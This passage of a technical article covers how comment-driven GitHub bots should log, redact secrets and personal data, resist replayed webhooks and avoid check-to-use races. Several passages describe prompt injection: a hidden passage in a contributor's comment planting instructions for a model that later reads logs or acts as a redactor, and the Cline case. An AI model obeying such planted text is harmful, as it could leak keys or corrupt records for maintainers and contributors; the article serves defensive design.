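 "body_length": 2316,
 "hmac_key": "2026-12",
 "body_hmac": "5b1f0c9e7a3d4286b0e95c17d2f8a6437c1e90ab35d6f28417be03c95ad8f26e"}
```

GitHub supplies the two identifiers, the parser supplies the command, and the bot picks the outcome from a short list. The last field is a digest, a fixed-length string computed from the comment. Changing even one character of the comment produces a completely different digest, so a maintainer can use it to check whether a text found elsewhere is the one the bot received.

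The record contains no words the contributor typed, so it includes neither the access key nor the hidden passage. A model that reads the log later therefore has no planted instruction to follow.

The other method would produce something like this, with descriptions in parentheses standing in for longer text:

```
{"comment_id": 2947105538,
 "text": "/retest\n(hidden passage)\n(terminal output)\nACCESS_KEY=[SECRET_1]\n(more output)"}
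```

The detector replaced the key but left the hidden passage, because such detectors detect only credentials and personal data, and the passage contains neither. This kind of redaction protects the contributor but not the next model that reads the log.

Logging only permitted fields makes some faults harder to find. If a stray character stops the parser from recognising "/retest", the record shows only that there was no command. A developer will be tempted to log the unrecognised line, which would put a stranger's text back in the log. A fixed reason code, such as one for a first line that starts with a slash but matches no command, gives most of the same help. Agents that diagnose faults may not need the text much either, judging by the defence that Pasquini and colleagues tested.

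If a bot summarises issues, its model's answers need the same treatment, because a summary can repeat the key. The bot's log could hold the issue number, the model's name, the length of the answer and whether the bot posted it.

### Why the digest needs a key

Anyone who has a digest made with a public hash function such as SHA-256 can hash guesses at the original text and check for a match, even though the function can't be reversed. A six-digit code has only a million possible values, and an ordinary laptop can try them all within seconds.

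Even a long comment can be recovered from its hash by guessing if most of its text is known. If the contributor had pasted a six-digit login code and then edited the comment to remove it, anyone who can read the edited comment would know all of the original except those six digits. They could then find the code from a plain hash in the log in at most a million guesses. Adding a random value (a salt) to each comment before hashing doesn't help if the log stores the salt beside the hash. A long random access key is safe from this kind of guessing, but there is no way to predict what people will paste.

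A keyed hash solves the problem by mixing in a secret. The usual construction is HMAC, which applies a hash function *H* twice:

HMAC(*K*, *m*) = *H*((*K* ⊕ *a*) ‖ *H*((*K* ⊕ *b*) ‖ *m*))

Here *m* is the message and *K* is the secret key, padded to the length of the hash function's input block. The values *a* and *b* are fixed public constants, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and ‖ joins them end to end. Without *K*, someone who has the log can't compute the digest of a guessed message to compare with the stored one. A random 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, which is too many to try.

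*SDLog* (Aghili, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions a system that uses HMAC to disguise IP addresses in logs. There are only about 4.3 billion addresses in IPv4, the older and still common format, so a plain hash would give them little protection. The same goes for GitHub's account numbers, so the example record stores the author's number unhashed.

The protection lasts only while the key stays secret, so access to the log must not also give access to the key. Even without the key, someone who can both read the log and post comments could test a guess at the redacted text by posting it and checking whether the bot logs the same digest. The bot can prevent this by putting the comment's identifier in front of the body before computing the HMAC, so that identical text in two comments gives two different digests.

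### Masks, tokens and destroyed keys

A project that stores the text has to decide what to replace each sensitive part with. Masking uses asterisks or a fixed word, which is simple, but a reader can no longer tell whether two masked values were the same.

*Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that replaces each distinct value with a numbered token, so a model can still link a name at the top of a document to the same name at the end. The system ignores capitalization but otherwise compares exact strings, so a full name becomes [PERSON_1] and the first name alone becomes [PERSON_2], as if they were different people. The program can turn tokens back into values if it keeps a table of them, but that table needs as much protection as the original text.

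A third technique keeps the text but lets someone delete every copy at once. The program encrypts each comment under its own key before storing it and keeps the keys somewhere else. Destroying a key makes every encrypted copy of that comment unreadable, including copies in backups that are hard to search. This fails if a backup also contains the key, or if somebody has saved a decrypted copy.

### How many secrets do scanners find?

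Recall is the share of real secrets that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are real. Recall matters more for redaction because a missed secret stays in the log, whereas a false alarm only removes something harmless.

*IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the example bot's situation because it tested scanners on GitHub issues. The researchers searched issues for possible secrets using 761 patterns and labelled the 54,148 results, of which 5,881 were real secrets. They then trained a small language model to judge each candidate from the 200 characters around it, and compared the model with two widely used scanners, TruffleHog and Gitleaks. OpenAI (2026) tested Privacy Filter, a small model that marks personal data and secrets, on a collection of credentials in source code.

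| Detector | Text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruffleHog | GitHub issues | 55.4% | 93.9% |
| Gitleaks | GitHub issues | 49.1% | 90.2% |
| IssueGuard | GitHub issues | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| IssueGuard | 178 other repositories | 51.0% | 86.7% |
| Privacy Filter | Source code | 74.7% | 96.5% |

The recall figures for issues are probably too high. The collection left out secrets that matched none of the 761 patterns, so the figures don't count scanners' failures to find them. OpenAI's figures count tokens, so they include partial credit for keys that the model only partly marked.

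Privacy Filter relies heavily on surrounding words to detect a secret. In OpenAI's tests on short invented examples, it found 70.8% of secrets when a phrase just before the value identified it, 41.6% when the phrase came after, and 36.1% when there was no phrase. A key that follows its variable name in terminal output is therefore much easier to detect than one on a line by itself.

Scanners can do far worse on unfamiliar material. In *Secrets That Survive Everything*, Gorijala (2026) ran nine scanners on 194 credentials in JavaScript that one organisation's websites sent to visitors. The best scanner that only reads the files found 36.6% of them. The best that also handles values as they appear when the page runs found 77.8%. All nine together missed 27 credentials (13.9%). Gorijala declares a conflict of interest as a tool developer, and web code from a single company is a poor model for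 comments. Still, a scanner with over 90% recall in its own tests can't be relied on to match that on different kinds of text.

Redaction is still needed when contributors are asked to be careful. Rahman and colleagues told 50 people to submit issues and look for secrets first. Without the tool, 66% of them still submitted a secret they had overlooked.

### Names, addresses and other personal data

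Personal data is harder to redact because a name or a medical detail has no fixed format. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector, combines patterns with a model that recognises names. Its results depend heavily on the test.

In the test by Yashwant and colleagues, Presidio caught all 900 items of personal data in 100 invented résumés. Pattern matching alone caught 800 and missed the name of every person listed as a reference. But the résumés shared one layout and drew on only five reference names. The researchers had also added patterns for addresses, told the software whose résumé it was reading, and written a list of exceptions so that it wouldn't mistake the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person. They describe a faster design with the same accuracy that takes about 13 milliseconds per document. The model call that follows takes about nine seconds, so the added delay is a poor reason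 to skip redaction.

*Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports that Presidio had a recall of 74.7% and a precision of 25.4% on mathematics tutoring conversations. About three of every four things it marked were harmless, so it might also redact harmless numbers in terminal output. Several language models found about as much personal information with far fewer false alarms, especially when the researchers indicated which parts of a message were about mathematics.

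*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) was the hardest test for Presidio. It used 1,000 invented records in 25 languages, with 51 types of data. On the most sensitive types, which include religion, criminal offences and dates of birth, Presidio's recall was 7%, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio found 2% of partial values, such as initials or the last four digits of a number, while the two language models found 78% and 84%.

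Part of the remaining error comes from disagreement about what to remove. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 models on 200 documents, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed data and careless removal. The best large models, working with file-editing tools, scored 0.71, and Privacy Filter scored 0.58. The researchers also asked 85 people to redact some of the documents. The participants removed 89.4% of the items that the researchers considered sensitive in any context, such as passwords, but 47.7% of those whose sensitivity depends on context. Some participants removed nearly all of the context-dependent items, and others hardly any.

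A large language model is therefore the most accurate redactor for varied text, but using one creates two problems. If the model runs on another company's servers, the project has to send the key to that company. The model also reads untrusted text, so instructions in the hidden passage could make it leave something in or add something. Designers can limit the damage by treating the redactor as a quarantined model that returns only the positions of characters to remove, and having ordinary code remove them. The hidden passage could still make the redactor miss the key, but the redactor couldn't write anything into the log. Privacy Filter avoids the first problem and much of the second, since it runs on a laptop and labels text without generating any.

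A specially trained model does very well on ordinary log lines. Aghili and colleagues labelled sensitive data, including addresses, usernames and file paths, in 32,000 lines from 16 systems. They also collected 41 patterns for detecting such data from research papers and three large companies. The best pattern for IP addresses found 85.1% of them, but the best one for identifiers such as user numbers found only 23.5%. A pattern for hardware addresses found none because it required the address to be the only thing on the line, but it found all of them once that requirement was removed.

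The order of the patterns also matters, because one pattern can replace part of a value that another is meant to match. When the researchers shuffled eight patterns 500 times, recall for web addresses ranged from 9.4% to 99.2%.

The trained model found 91.2% of the sensitive data in systems absent from its training data. After further training on 100 labelled lines from the system being tested, it found 99.5%. Labelling 100 lines takes perhaps an hour, which is worthwhile for a project with a lot of old logs to clean. Comments vary much more than log lines, so training on 100 labelled comments would probably help less.

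### What 99% recall leaves behind

A detector with 99% recall, which is better than any secret scanner in the table, would remove 9,900 of 10,000 secrets and leave 100 in the log. Anyone who steals the log needs only one that still works. In general, a recall of *r* leaves *N*(1 − *r*) of *N* secrets, so Gitleaks, with a recall of 90.2%, would leave 980.

A small project is more likely to have all its secrets caught. If the detector has a 99% chance of catching each secret, independently of the others, the chance that it catches all of *n* secrets is 0.99^*n*, which falls to about one half at only 69 secrets.

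Misses are rarely independent, though. A scanner that doesn't know a company's new key format will miss every key in that format, just as the patterns missed every reference's name in the résumés. The average detection rate can therefore be high while one group of people gets no protection. A second scanner helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses.

The permitted-field record would contain none of the 10,000 secrets, whatever their format.

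### How secrets get past a mask

GitHub's *Secrets* page warns that redaction is not guaranteed even for a project's registered secrets, which should be the easiest to mask because the program already knows them. The runner can redact only the secrets that the current job uses, and it must recognise them in whatever form they appear.

GitHub's *Secure use reference* explains that the mask relies largely on exact matches. If a maintainer registers a block of JSON as one secret and a program prints a single password from it, the password appears in the log. GitHub also tells maintainers to register each encoded form of a secret separately. An earlier edition of the guidance said the mask also looked for common encodings such as Base64, so it catches some encoded secrets. But a program can change a value in many ways, including the double encoding used in the tj-actions/changed-files attack.

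Splitting a secret has the same effect. If a terminal wraps a long key onto a second line and the contributor copies both lines, a search for the exact key won't find it. Models detect split secrets better than exact matching does, but not reliably. When OpenAI broke up personal data and secrets with unusual spacing, Privacy Filter's recall was 63.1%.

Whether GitHub masks the contributor's unregistered key depends on the formats listed in GitHub's *Secrets reference*. Most of them belong to Microsoft's Azure services, GitHub itself or package registries, and a few are general types such as database connection strings. The list does not include Amazon's access keys.

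### Text that never reaches the redactor

A redactor can only clean the text that passes through it, and a comment can reach storage in other ways. The example bot's pseudocode discards the delivery after parsing the comment, but if `parse` fails on an odd character, the programming language may produce an error report that includes the value it failed on, which is the whole comment. A crash report can include a copy of the program's memory. A network library with debugging switched on may print each request before the bot's code runs.

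Queues can hold unredacted text, which is easy to overlook. A busy project may keep webhook deliveries, including the raw comments, in a queue until the bot can process them. Many queues also set aside messages that fail several times so that a developer can examine them later, which means comments that break the parser tend to be kept longest.

GitHub advises maintainers to test their workflows with both valid and invalid input and read the logs, because it isn't always obvious what a tool prints when it fails. A project can also post a comment containing a unique fake key, force an error, and search every log, queue, trace and error report for the key. The search should include each half of the key and the key's common encodings.

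Some projects store everything first and redact it later, perhaps with a nightly job. By then other copies of the log may exist, and the job will clean only the copy it was configured to clean. If a workflow log contains an unredacted secret, GitHub advises both deleting the log and replacing the secret. When the secret belongs to a contributor, the project can't replace it and has to tell the contributor to do so.

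### When an investigator needs the original

The best argument for keeping raw text is that an attacker's failed attempts are a warning, which is the reasoning behind David C's advice on logging. A record of only identifiers and lengths can't show that somebody spent a week trying different wordings. After a successful attack, the wording may also be the only clue to what the agent was told to do.

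The investigator can often use the comment's identifier to get the text from GitHub, so the project doesn't have to keep and protect an extra copy. The investigator then recomputes the HMAC from the fetched comment. If it matches the one in the log, the fetched text is what the bot received.

If the author has edited the comment, the digest won't match, which reveals the change but doesn't recover the old text. If the author has deleted it, there is nothing to fetch. Attackers have good reason to do either. Bargury could study the deleted issue from the Cline case only because a public archive had a copy, and that archive doesn't cover private repositories.

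The alternative is to keep the comments in a separate, short-lived store. The bot encrypts each comment on arrival with a public key, which can't decrypt it. Only the people who handle incidents hold the matching private key, so someone who takes over the bot can't read the old comments. The project uses a new key pair each day and destroys each private key after a set time.

Choosing how long to keep text is a compromise between protecting privacy and preserving evidence of attacks that are discovered late. At Cline, 20 days passed between the planted issue and the altered package. Deleting text after two weeks would have destroyed the evidence before most people knew there was anything to investigate, but a 30-day limit would have preserved it.

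I think the bot with three commands doesn't need such a store. No model reads its comments, so only the wording of a comment's first line could have caused a problem, and the log already records how the bot interpreted that line. The store is much easier to justify for a bot that summarises or fixes bugs, because the text may well be the cause. Investigators should then keep the recovered text away from any agent with tools.

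### European rules on logs

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for its purpose and restricts how long they may keep data that identifies people. Logging full comments "in case they are useful" is hard to justify under either rule. The permitted-field record fits much better, but the commenter's account number is still personal data, so the project needs a reason to keep it and a date for deleting it. Another EU law will require some organisations to keep more data.

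The AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. A system already on the market before the relevant date generally falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

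A bot that reruns tests is almost certainly not high-risk. A company's agent that uses comments to judge its employees' work might be, since the listed areas include managing workers. Even then, the two laws conflict less than they seem to. The AI Act requires a record of events that helps to identify risks and monitor the system. It specifies that the log must include some of the input data only for remote biometric identification. The company could therefore keep its permitted-field records for six months or more and destroy the keys to the raw comments after 30 days, as long as the remaining records are enough to trace how the system behaved.

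## How is a replayed command made to do nothing?

The contributor in the example typed "/retest" once, but the bot received the comment twice. The second arrival should be a no-op, meaning that the bot accepts it but changes nothing. To do this, the bot has to record which commands it has already accepted, which usually takes only a few lines of code. The hard cases are two copies arriving at the same moment and a crash halfway through processing the first copy.

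### Where the second copy comes from

Most repeated commands are accidents. According to GitHub's *Handling failed webhook deliveries*, GitHub records a delivery as failed if the server takes longer than 30 seconds to respond. If the bot responds only after deploying, and the deployment takes 40 seconds, GitHub records a failure even though the deployment worked. GitHub doesn't resend failed deliveries automatically, but it suggests that projects run a scheduled script to do so. The script would then send the bot a command it has already carried out. Someone with admin access to the repository can also manually resend any delivery from the past three days, according to GitHub's *Redelivering webhooks*.

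The project's own software produces repeats too. A queue typically gives a message to a second worker if the first doesn't confirm in time that it has finished. When an operator reruns a failed workflow, it processes the same comment again and repeats any steps that had already worked. After an outage, a maintainer might have the bot scan recent comments for commands it missed, and the scan will also find commands it already handled.

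An attacker who wants to resend a message first needs a copy. Svix's *What is a replay attack?* lists some likely sources: a log or error-tracking service that stored whole requests, a badly configured proxy, and an old server address that the attacker now controls. (Svix sells software for sending webhooks.) A log of complete deliveries therefore holds commands that somebody could resend. The permitted-field record doesn't have this problem because it contains neither the message nor its signature.

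### Why a valid signature doesn't help

GitHub's signature is an HMAC (a keyed hash), which the bot checks by recomputing it from the request body and the webhook's secret and comparing the results. An exact copy of a request has the same body, so an attacker can resend it an hour or a year later and pass the check without knowing the secret.

The Go language project's Oscar code has a function that checks the HMAC of the body and returns the body if the HMAC matches. A replayed delivery would pass this check, so any protection against replays has to be elsewhere in the program.

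The bot still has to check the signature correctly, because otherwise anyone could forge a delivery. It must compute the HMAC from the raw bytes it received, since decoding the JSON and re-encoding it can change the spacing and therefore the HMAC. GitHub's *Validating webhook deliveries* also tells developers not to compare signatures with the ordinary `==` operator. That operator may stop at the first character that differs, so an attacker who measures response times could learn how much of a forged signature is correct.

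GitHub's signature covers less than a developer might assume. GitHub documents it as a digest of the request body alone, so it doesn't cover any of the headers or include a time of sending. This has two consequences:

- The signature never expires. A copy remains valid until the project changes the webhook's secret.
- An attacker can change the delivery identifier. It is in a header called `X-GitHub-Delivery`, and the signature still matches if the header contains something else.

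GitHub's *Best practices for using webhooks*, in the edition for its self-hosted Enterprise Server, recommends using the `X-GitHub-Delivery` header to protect against replay attacks, and notes that a redelivery keeps the original identifier. A bot that remembers these identifiers will recognise a redelivery or an exact copy of an earlier request. But the signature doesn't cover this header, so an attacker who can send a captured request can also change the identifier, and the bot would then treat the copy as a new event. To prevent this, the bot has to use an identifier inside the signed body, such as the comment's number.

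### Signed timestamps

Other platforms sign the time as well. Slack, the workplace messaging service, signs a version number, a timestamp and the raw body, joined with colons. The payments company Stripe signs the timestamp and the body, joined with a full stop. Standard Webhooks is a shared specification from a committee that includes representatives of Zapier and Twilio, according to Willison's *Standard Webhooks 1.0.0*. Its signature also covers the message's identifier, as sample code from Zapier shows.

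| Scheme | What the signature covers | Usual limit on age |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Body | None |
| Slack | Version, timestamp, body | 5 minutes |
| Stripe | Timestamp, body | 5 minutes |
| Standard Webhooks | Identifier, timestamp, body | 5 minutes |

The receiver rejects a message if its timestamp is too far from the current time. An attacker can't change the timestamp without invalidating the signature, so a captured message can be replayed for only a few minutes.

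A shorter time limit gives attackers less time to replay a message but rejects more genuine messages. Svix reports that timestamp errors come far more often from a receiver whose clock has drifted than from a replay. The bot should check the timestamp when the message arrives, not when a worker takes it from the queue. Otherwise, a ten-minute backlog will make every waiting message look like an attack. In Stripe's libraries, setting the tolerance to zero turns the check off instead of making it as strict as possible.

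A GitHub bot can get part of this protection from the comment's creation time, which GitHub includes in the signed body so an attacker can't alter it. The bot could refuse any "/deploy staging" comment more than an hour old. This is sensible even without an attacker, since a deployment requested yesterday may no longer be wanted. A five-minute limit would be too short, because it would reject most of the deliveries that a project resends after an outage.

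### Two workers, one command

A natural way to remember commands is to look for a record, and then act if there isn't one:

```
if no record exists for comment_id:
    add a record for comment_id
    carry out the command
```

Microsoft's sample code for its Azure OpenAI service also begins by looking up the webhook's identifier among those already processed. This works if the bot handles one message at a time, but a busy bot has several workers. If two of them receive copies of "/deploy staging" a few milliseconds apart, the second may look for a record before the first has added one. In that case neither finds a record, so both add one and deploy.

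Nassar (2015), in *Stripe Webhooks Security Concern*, reports that his company's webhook code ran twice even though it first checked its table of event identifiers. A race between workers can cause this. It can also happen because Stripe, according to its documentation, occasionally creates two events with different identifiers for the same occurrence.

Adding a delay makes the race less likely but doesn't remove it. Some agents in the GitHub census wait eight seconds before acting on a claim, which is safe only if every competing claim appears within that time.

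A database can close the gap by checking and recording in a single step. The developer declares that no two rows in a table may have the same comment number, which is called a uniqueness constraint. Both workers then try to insert a row without looking first. The database lets one insertion succeed and rejects the other, however close together they arrive. The end of the example bot's `handle` function becomes:

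```
    command = parse(event.comment.body)
    discard the comment body
    if command is NONE: respond 200 and stop
    if not may_give(author, command, issue): respond 200 and stop

    target = commit the command applies to, as of now
    key    = new random identifier

    inserted = INSERT INTO commands
                 (comment_id, command, issue, target, key, state)
               VALUES (..., 'PENDING')
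               ON CONFLICT (comment_id) DO NOTHING

    respond 200
    if inserted == 1: wake a worker
```

The PostgreSQL database accepts an `ON CONFLICT` clause like this one and reports how many rows it inserted. If it inserted one row, this is the first copy of the comment. If it inserted none, an earlier copy was already recorded and the bot has nothing left to do.

The duplicate gets a 200 response, which means success. An error would be misleading because nothing is wrong. It might also cause more repeats, since a script that resends failed deliveries would send the same comment again on every run.

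The bot has to insert the row before it responds. If it responded first and then crashed, GitHub would list the delivery as successful, no script would resend it, and the command would be lost. *Event Delivery Semantics* (2026), a draft published through the Internet Engineering Task Force, defines an "accepted" delivery as one whose receipt the receiver has acknowledged, which doesn't show that the receiver has done the work. But the bot can't wait for the deployment before responding, because of GitHub's 30-second limit. Storing the row takes milliseconds, and a worker can carry out the command later.

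On the workflow route, the table has to be stored outside the runner. A hosted runner is usually a fresh machine for each job, so a file that one run saves to disk won't be there for the next.

### Which identifier to remember

The pseudocode uses the comment's number as its key, meaning the value that must be unique. Other keys miss different repeats, and each may also block something that a person really wanted:

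| Key | Repeats it misses | Legitimate requests it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery identifier | Copies with an altered header, scans of old comments, reruns of a workflow | Redelivery of a command that failed |
| Comment | The same command posted in two comments | Another try at a failed command, a new command added by editing |
| Comment, command and target commit | The same command in two comments, and any copy that arrives after the target has changed | Another try at a failed command on the same commit |
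| Command and target commit | Any copy that arrives after the target has changed | A second "/retest" of the same code |

A delivery identifier belongs to a message, so scans and workflows, which don't involve messages, don't have one. Platforms also differ on whether the identifier stays the same when a message is redelivered. GitHub keeps it, but Smartcar, which connects apps to cars, gives every attempt a new `deliveryId` and keeps only the `eventId` the same. A developer who moved a bot's code from GitHub to Smartcar and picked the field by its name would have no protection against redelivered messages.

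It is safer to use the comment alone as the key and store the commit in the row, as the pseudocode does. Adding the command and the commit to the key can let a replay through, because a comment event doesn't specify a commit and the bot has to look up which one "/deploy staging" refers to. Suppose the latest commit is A when the comment first arrives, and B when a copy arrives an hour later. If the bot looks up the commit again, the copy gets a new key and the bot deploys B, which nobody requested.

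The longer key is useful if a comment may contain several commands, because a key with only the comment's number would let the first command through and block the rest. In that case, the bot can add the command's position in the comment to the key and still leave out the commit.

A key made of only the command and the commit, without the comment, has the opposite fault, because it would block repeats that people intend. People mostly type "/retest" because a test failed for no good reason and they want to run it again on the same code. The key would work better for staging, where it would sensibly merge the requests of two maintainers who both ask for the same commit.

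For the example bot, the comment's number is the best choice. The bot accepts only one command per comment and ignores edits, so the only legitimate request this choice blocks is a retry of a failed command. In that case, the contributor can post a new comment or an operator can reset the row. Stripe similarly recommends identifying its duplicate events by their type and the object they concern.

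The bot may need to record refused commands too. Suppose it refuses a contributor's "/deploy staging" on Monday, the contributor becomes a maintainer on Tuesday, and somebody redelivers Monday's messages on Wednesday. Without a record of the refusal, the bot would then deploy.

### How long to keep the records

A deduplication record is useful for as long as another copy of the command could arrive. The senders' own rules set a minimum:

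| Sender | How long it may send the same event |
|---|---|
| GitHub | 3 days, on request |
| GitHub Enterprise Server | 7 days, on request |
| Stripe | 3 days automatically, up to 30 days on request |
| OpenAI | 72 hours automatically |
| Google's Gemini API | 24 hours automatically |

The seven-day figure comes from GitHub's instructions for Enterprise Server. The last two rows matter for a bot that starts a long job on a model and waits for a webhook with the result. OpenAI also says in *Webhooks* that internal faults occasionally produce duplicates, and Google retries until the receiver confirms success or the 24 hours have passed.

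Svix recommends keeping identifiers for a much shorter time, five to ten minutes when the limit on age is five minutes, because the timestamp check would reject anything older. This reasoning holds for an attacker, who can't sign a new timestamp, but it overlooks retries by the sender. Stripe generates a new timestamp and signature for every retry. 360Learning's *Event payload and headers* describes the same arrangement for a training platform's webhooks, which keep the same identifier but update the timestamp on each attempt. Suppose a bot carries out a command but its response gets lost, and the sender retries an hour later with a new timestamp that passes the check. If the bot has already deleted the identifier, it will carry out the command a second time.

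For GitHub comments, even seven days may be too short. An attacker's copy stays valid until the secret changes, and a scan can go back to the project's first comment. One solution is to keep the records permanently. A bot that accepts 1,000 commands a day and stores 100 bytes for each would use about 37 megabytes a year. The records contain none of the contributor's text.

Alternatively, the bot can delete old records if it also limits the age of the comments it accepts. If it refuses any comment created more than seven days ago and keeps each record until at least eight days after the comment's creation, every copy is either too old or still on record. The extra day allows for differences between clocks. The two periods have to change together. If a maintainer later raised the age limit to 30 days without changing the deletion rule, the bot could accept a replayed comment that was between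 8 and 30 days old.

A bot that stores only the highest comment number so far and ignores anything lower will miss comments that arrive out of order. If comment 502 arrives before comment 501, the bot will ignore 501 without ever having processed it. Stripe doesn't guarantee the order of its events, and tells developers not to use an event's creation time to decide whether they have already processed it.

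### Commands that are safe to repeat

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. "/label" is idempotent without any extra work, because adding a label that an issue already has changes nothing. For deployments, the worker should receive the commit stored in the row, because "deploy commit A" is idempotent, while "deploy the latest version" may deploy a different version the second time. "/retest" uses more machine time with each run, unless the bot turns it into something like "make sure a test run exists for this comment".

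Idempotent commands are a good second line of defence, in case a record goes missing. But they protect only against repeats with nothing in between. Write *A*(*s*) for the state of the staging server after somebody deploys commit A on top of state *s*, and *B*(*s*) likewise for commit B. Then

*A*(*A*(*s*)) = *A*(*s*), but *A*(*B*(*A*(*s*))) ≠ *B*(*A*(*s*)).

Suppose a maintainer deploys A and a colleague then deploys B. If a copy of the first command arrives while the colleague is still testing B, the server goes back to A. A replayed "/label" can also restore a label that somebody has removed. The bot also needs the record to prevent these reversals.

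If the row includes the version that staging was running when the bot accepted the command, the deployment service can also check that staging is still running that version before installing A. A late copy fails this check unless somebody has since restored the original version.

### A crash between the record and the deed

Suppose a worker takes the row for "/deploy staging", calls the deployment service, and marks the row as completed. If the worker crashes before the call, during it, or after it but before updating the row, the row is still PENDING when the bot restarts. The bot's own database does not show when the crash happened.

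The bot can handle such rows in two ways. If it leaves them alone, each command takes effect at most once, but some never do (at-most-once behaviour). If it retries them, each command takes effect at least once, provided that the bot eventually recovers, but some take effect twice (at-least-once behaviour). Webhook senders usually choose at-least-once delivery. Prolific, a service that finds participants for research studies, promises it in *Idempotency and the X-Event-ID Header* and leaves the receiver to skip repeats.

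Without separate states, the developer makes this choice unknowingly through the order of the bot's steps. If the bot records a command before acting on it, a crash between the two steps loses the command, because the bot finds the record and ignores the next copy. If it acts first, a crash before the record is added causes the next copy to run the command again. With PENDING and COMPLETED states, the bot can at least identify commands that may or may not have run and handle them differently.

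A row may be PENDING because its worker has crashed or only because the worker is slow. Bots usually give each worker a time limit, after which another may take over. If the limit is ten minutes and the first deployment takes eleven, two workers will be deploying at once. A longer limit makes this rarer but delays recovery from crashes.

These problems don't arise if the command changes only the bot's own database. If "/retest" only increased a counter there, the bot could increase the counter and mark the row as completed in one transaction, so a crash would leave either both changes or neither. The staging server is a separate system, so the bot's database can't include it in the transaction.

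### Passing a key to the next service

The deployment service can solve most of this problem if it also keeps a record of what it has done. The bot sends an idempotency key with each request, and the service uses the key to detect a second attempt. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) proposes a standard way to do this. It uses the example of a client whose request times out, so the client can't tell whether the server finished the job or whether it is safe to try again. A worker that crashed during a deployment has the same problem.

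Under their proposal, the service's response depends on what it knows about the key:

| The service has | Response |
|---|---|
| Never received the key | Carries out the request |
| Finished a request with this key | Returns the earlier result, whether success or error |
| Not yet finished a request with this key | Returns error 409 (conflict) |
| Received the key with different contents | Returns error 422 |

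The service can store a fingerprint of each request, such as a checksum, to detect when a repeated key arrives with different contents. It also returns error 409 when a second worker takes over from a slow one too early and sends the same key, which prevents another deployment from starting.

The bot has to create the key before the first attempt and store it in the row, as in the pseudocode. If the worker made a new key before each call, the key would differ after a crash and the service would treat the request as new. The row also has to store the commit, because a worker that looked up the latest commit again might send the old key with a different commit. That should produce error 422, which would at least reveal the mistake.

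The comment's number is a risky key because it is public. Jena and Dalal recommend random identifiers, because a client that can guess another client's key may be able to fetch the stored result. They also advise combining the key with something else the service knows about the client.

Stripe sends its customers event identifiers to remember with its webhooks. It also accepts an `Idempotency-Key` header from them when it takes payments, according to Jena and Dalal, who list Adyen and WorldPay among the other companies that use it. PayPal calls its header `PayPal-Request-Id`, and Square puts the key in the body of the request. Jena and Dalal's text is a working draft marked to expire in April 2026, so a developer should follow the rules of the particular service.

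One of those rules sets how long the service stores a key. The draft lets each service set this period and requires it to publish any expiry policy. If the service deletes keys after a day and the bot is down for the weekend, a retry on Monday will start a second deployment even though the key is correct. The bot should therefore stop retrying automatically before the key expires.

### Why the bot can't guarantee exactly one deployment

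Suppose the deployment service doesn't support keys or report what it has deployed. The bot sends a request to deploy commit A, and the connection drops before a response arrives. Either the request never reached the service, or the service deployed A and its response got lost.

The bot has the same information in both cases, so any rule it follows must lead to the same action in both. Sending the request again results in two deployments in the second case, while not sending it results in none in the first. More records, more workers or a better database inside the bot can't change this, because the bot still can't tell whether the receiving system carried out the first request. A service advertised as "exactly once" must therefore either rely on the receiving system to recognise repeats or limit the guarantee to effects inside its own database.

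If the service doesn't support idempotency keys but can list its deployments, the bot can attach the comment's number to each request and search the list for that number before retrying. This usually works, but the first request may still be in transit when the bot checks, so it is safer for the bot to wait longer than a request could plausibly take before checking.

If neither option exists, the maintainer has to choose which mistake does less harm. The bot can retry "/retest", since the worst result is some wasted machine time. It can also retry "/label" within a few seconds, before anyone is likely to have changed the labels. For "/deploy staging", it is better for the bot to stop and post a fixed message asking a maintainer to check the server. The maintainer can see which version is running and, if necessary, type the command again in a new comment.

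## What if the comment or the code changes after the check, or the agent repeats its own action?

A bot that ignores every replayed comment can still deploy code that nobody approved, because the code that "/deploy staging" refers to can change after a maintainer approves it. Engineers call the interval between checking something and acting on it the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. An agent can also repeat its own actions partway through a run, and a record of accepted comments doesn't prevent that.

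### A push one second after the command

Suppose the example bot also accepts "/deploy staging" on pull requests, so that maintainers can try a change before merging it. A maintainer has reviewed commit A and found no problems.

| Time | Event | Latest commit |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The maintainer finishes the review | A |
| 10:02:11 | The maintainer comments "/deploy staging" | A |
| 10:02:12 | The pull request's author pushes another commit | B |
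| 10:02:14 | The bot confirms that the maintainer may deploy, then asks GitHub for the latest commit | B |
| 10:02:20 | The bot deploys | B |

The check was correct, because the maintainer had permission to deploy. But staging now runs code that only its author has read.

The bot has to look up the commit because GitHub's comment events don't specify one. GitLab's and Bitbucket's do, according to Red Hat, whose Pipelines as Code software starts jobs from comments. The example bot's `handle` function has the same gap, because the author may push B before the bot looks up and stores the commit.

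Several large companies have made this mistake. In *Who's SHA is it Anyway*, Khan describes how Google's Cloud Build fetched the latest commit after a maintainer's approval comment. He received $30,000 for finding the flaw. BoostSecurity's *Split-Second Side Doors* describes an NVIDIA bot that copied a pull request's code into the main repository after a similar comment. The bot could also change workflow files, which GitHub doesn't let a workflow's ordinary token do, so an attacker could have added their own workflow.

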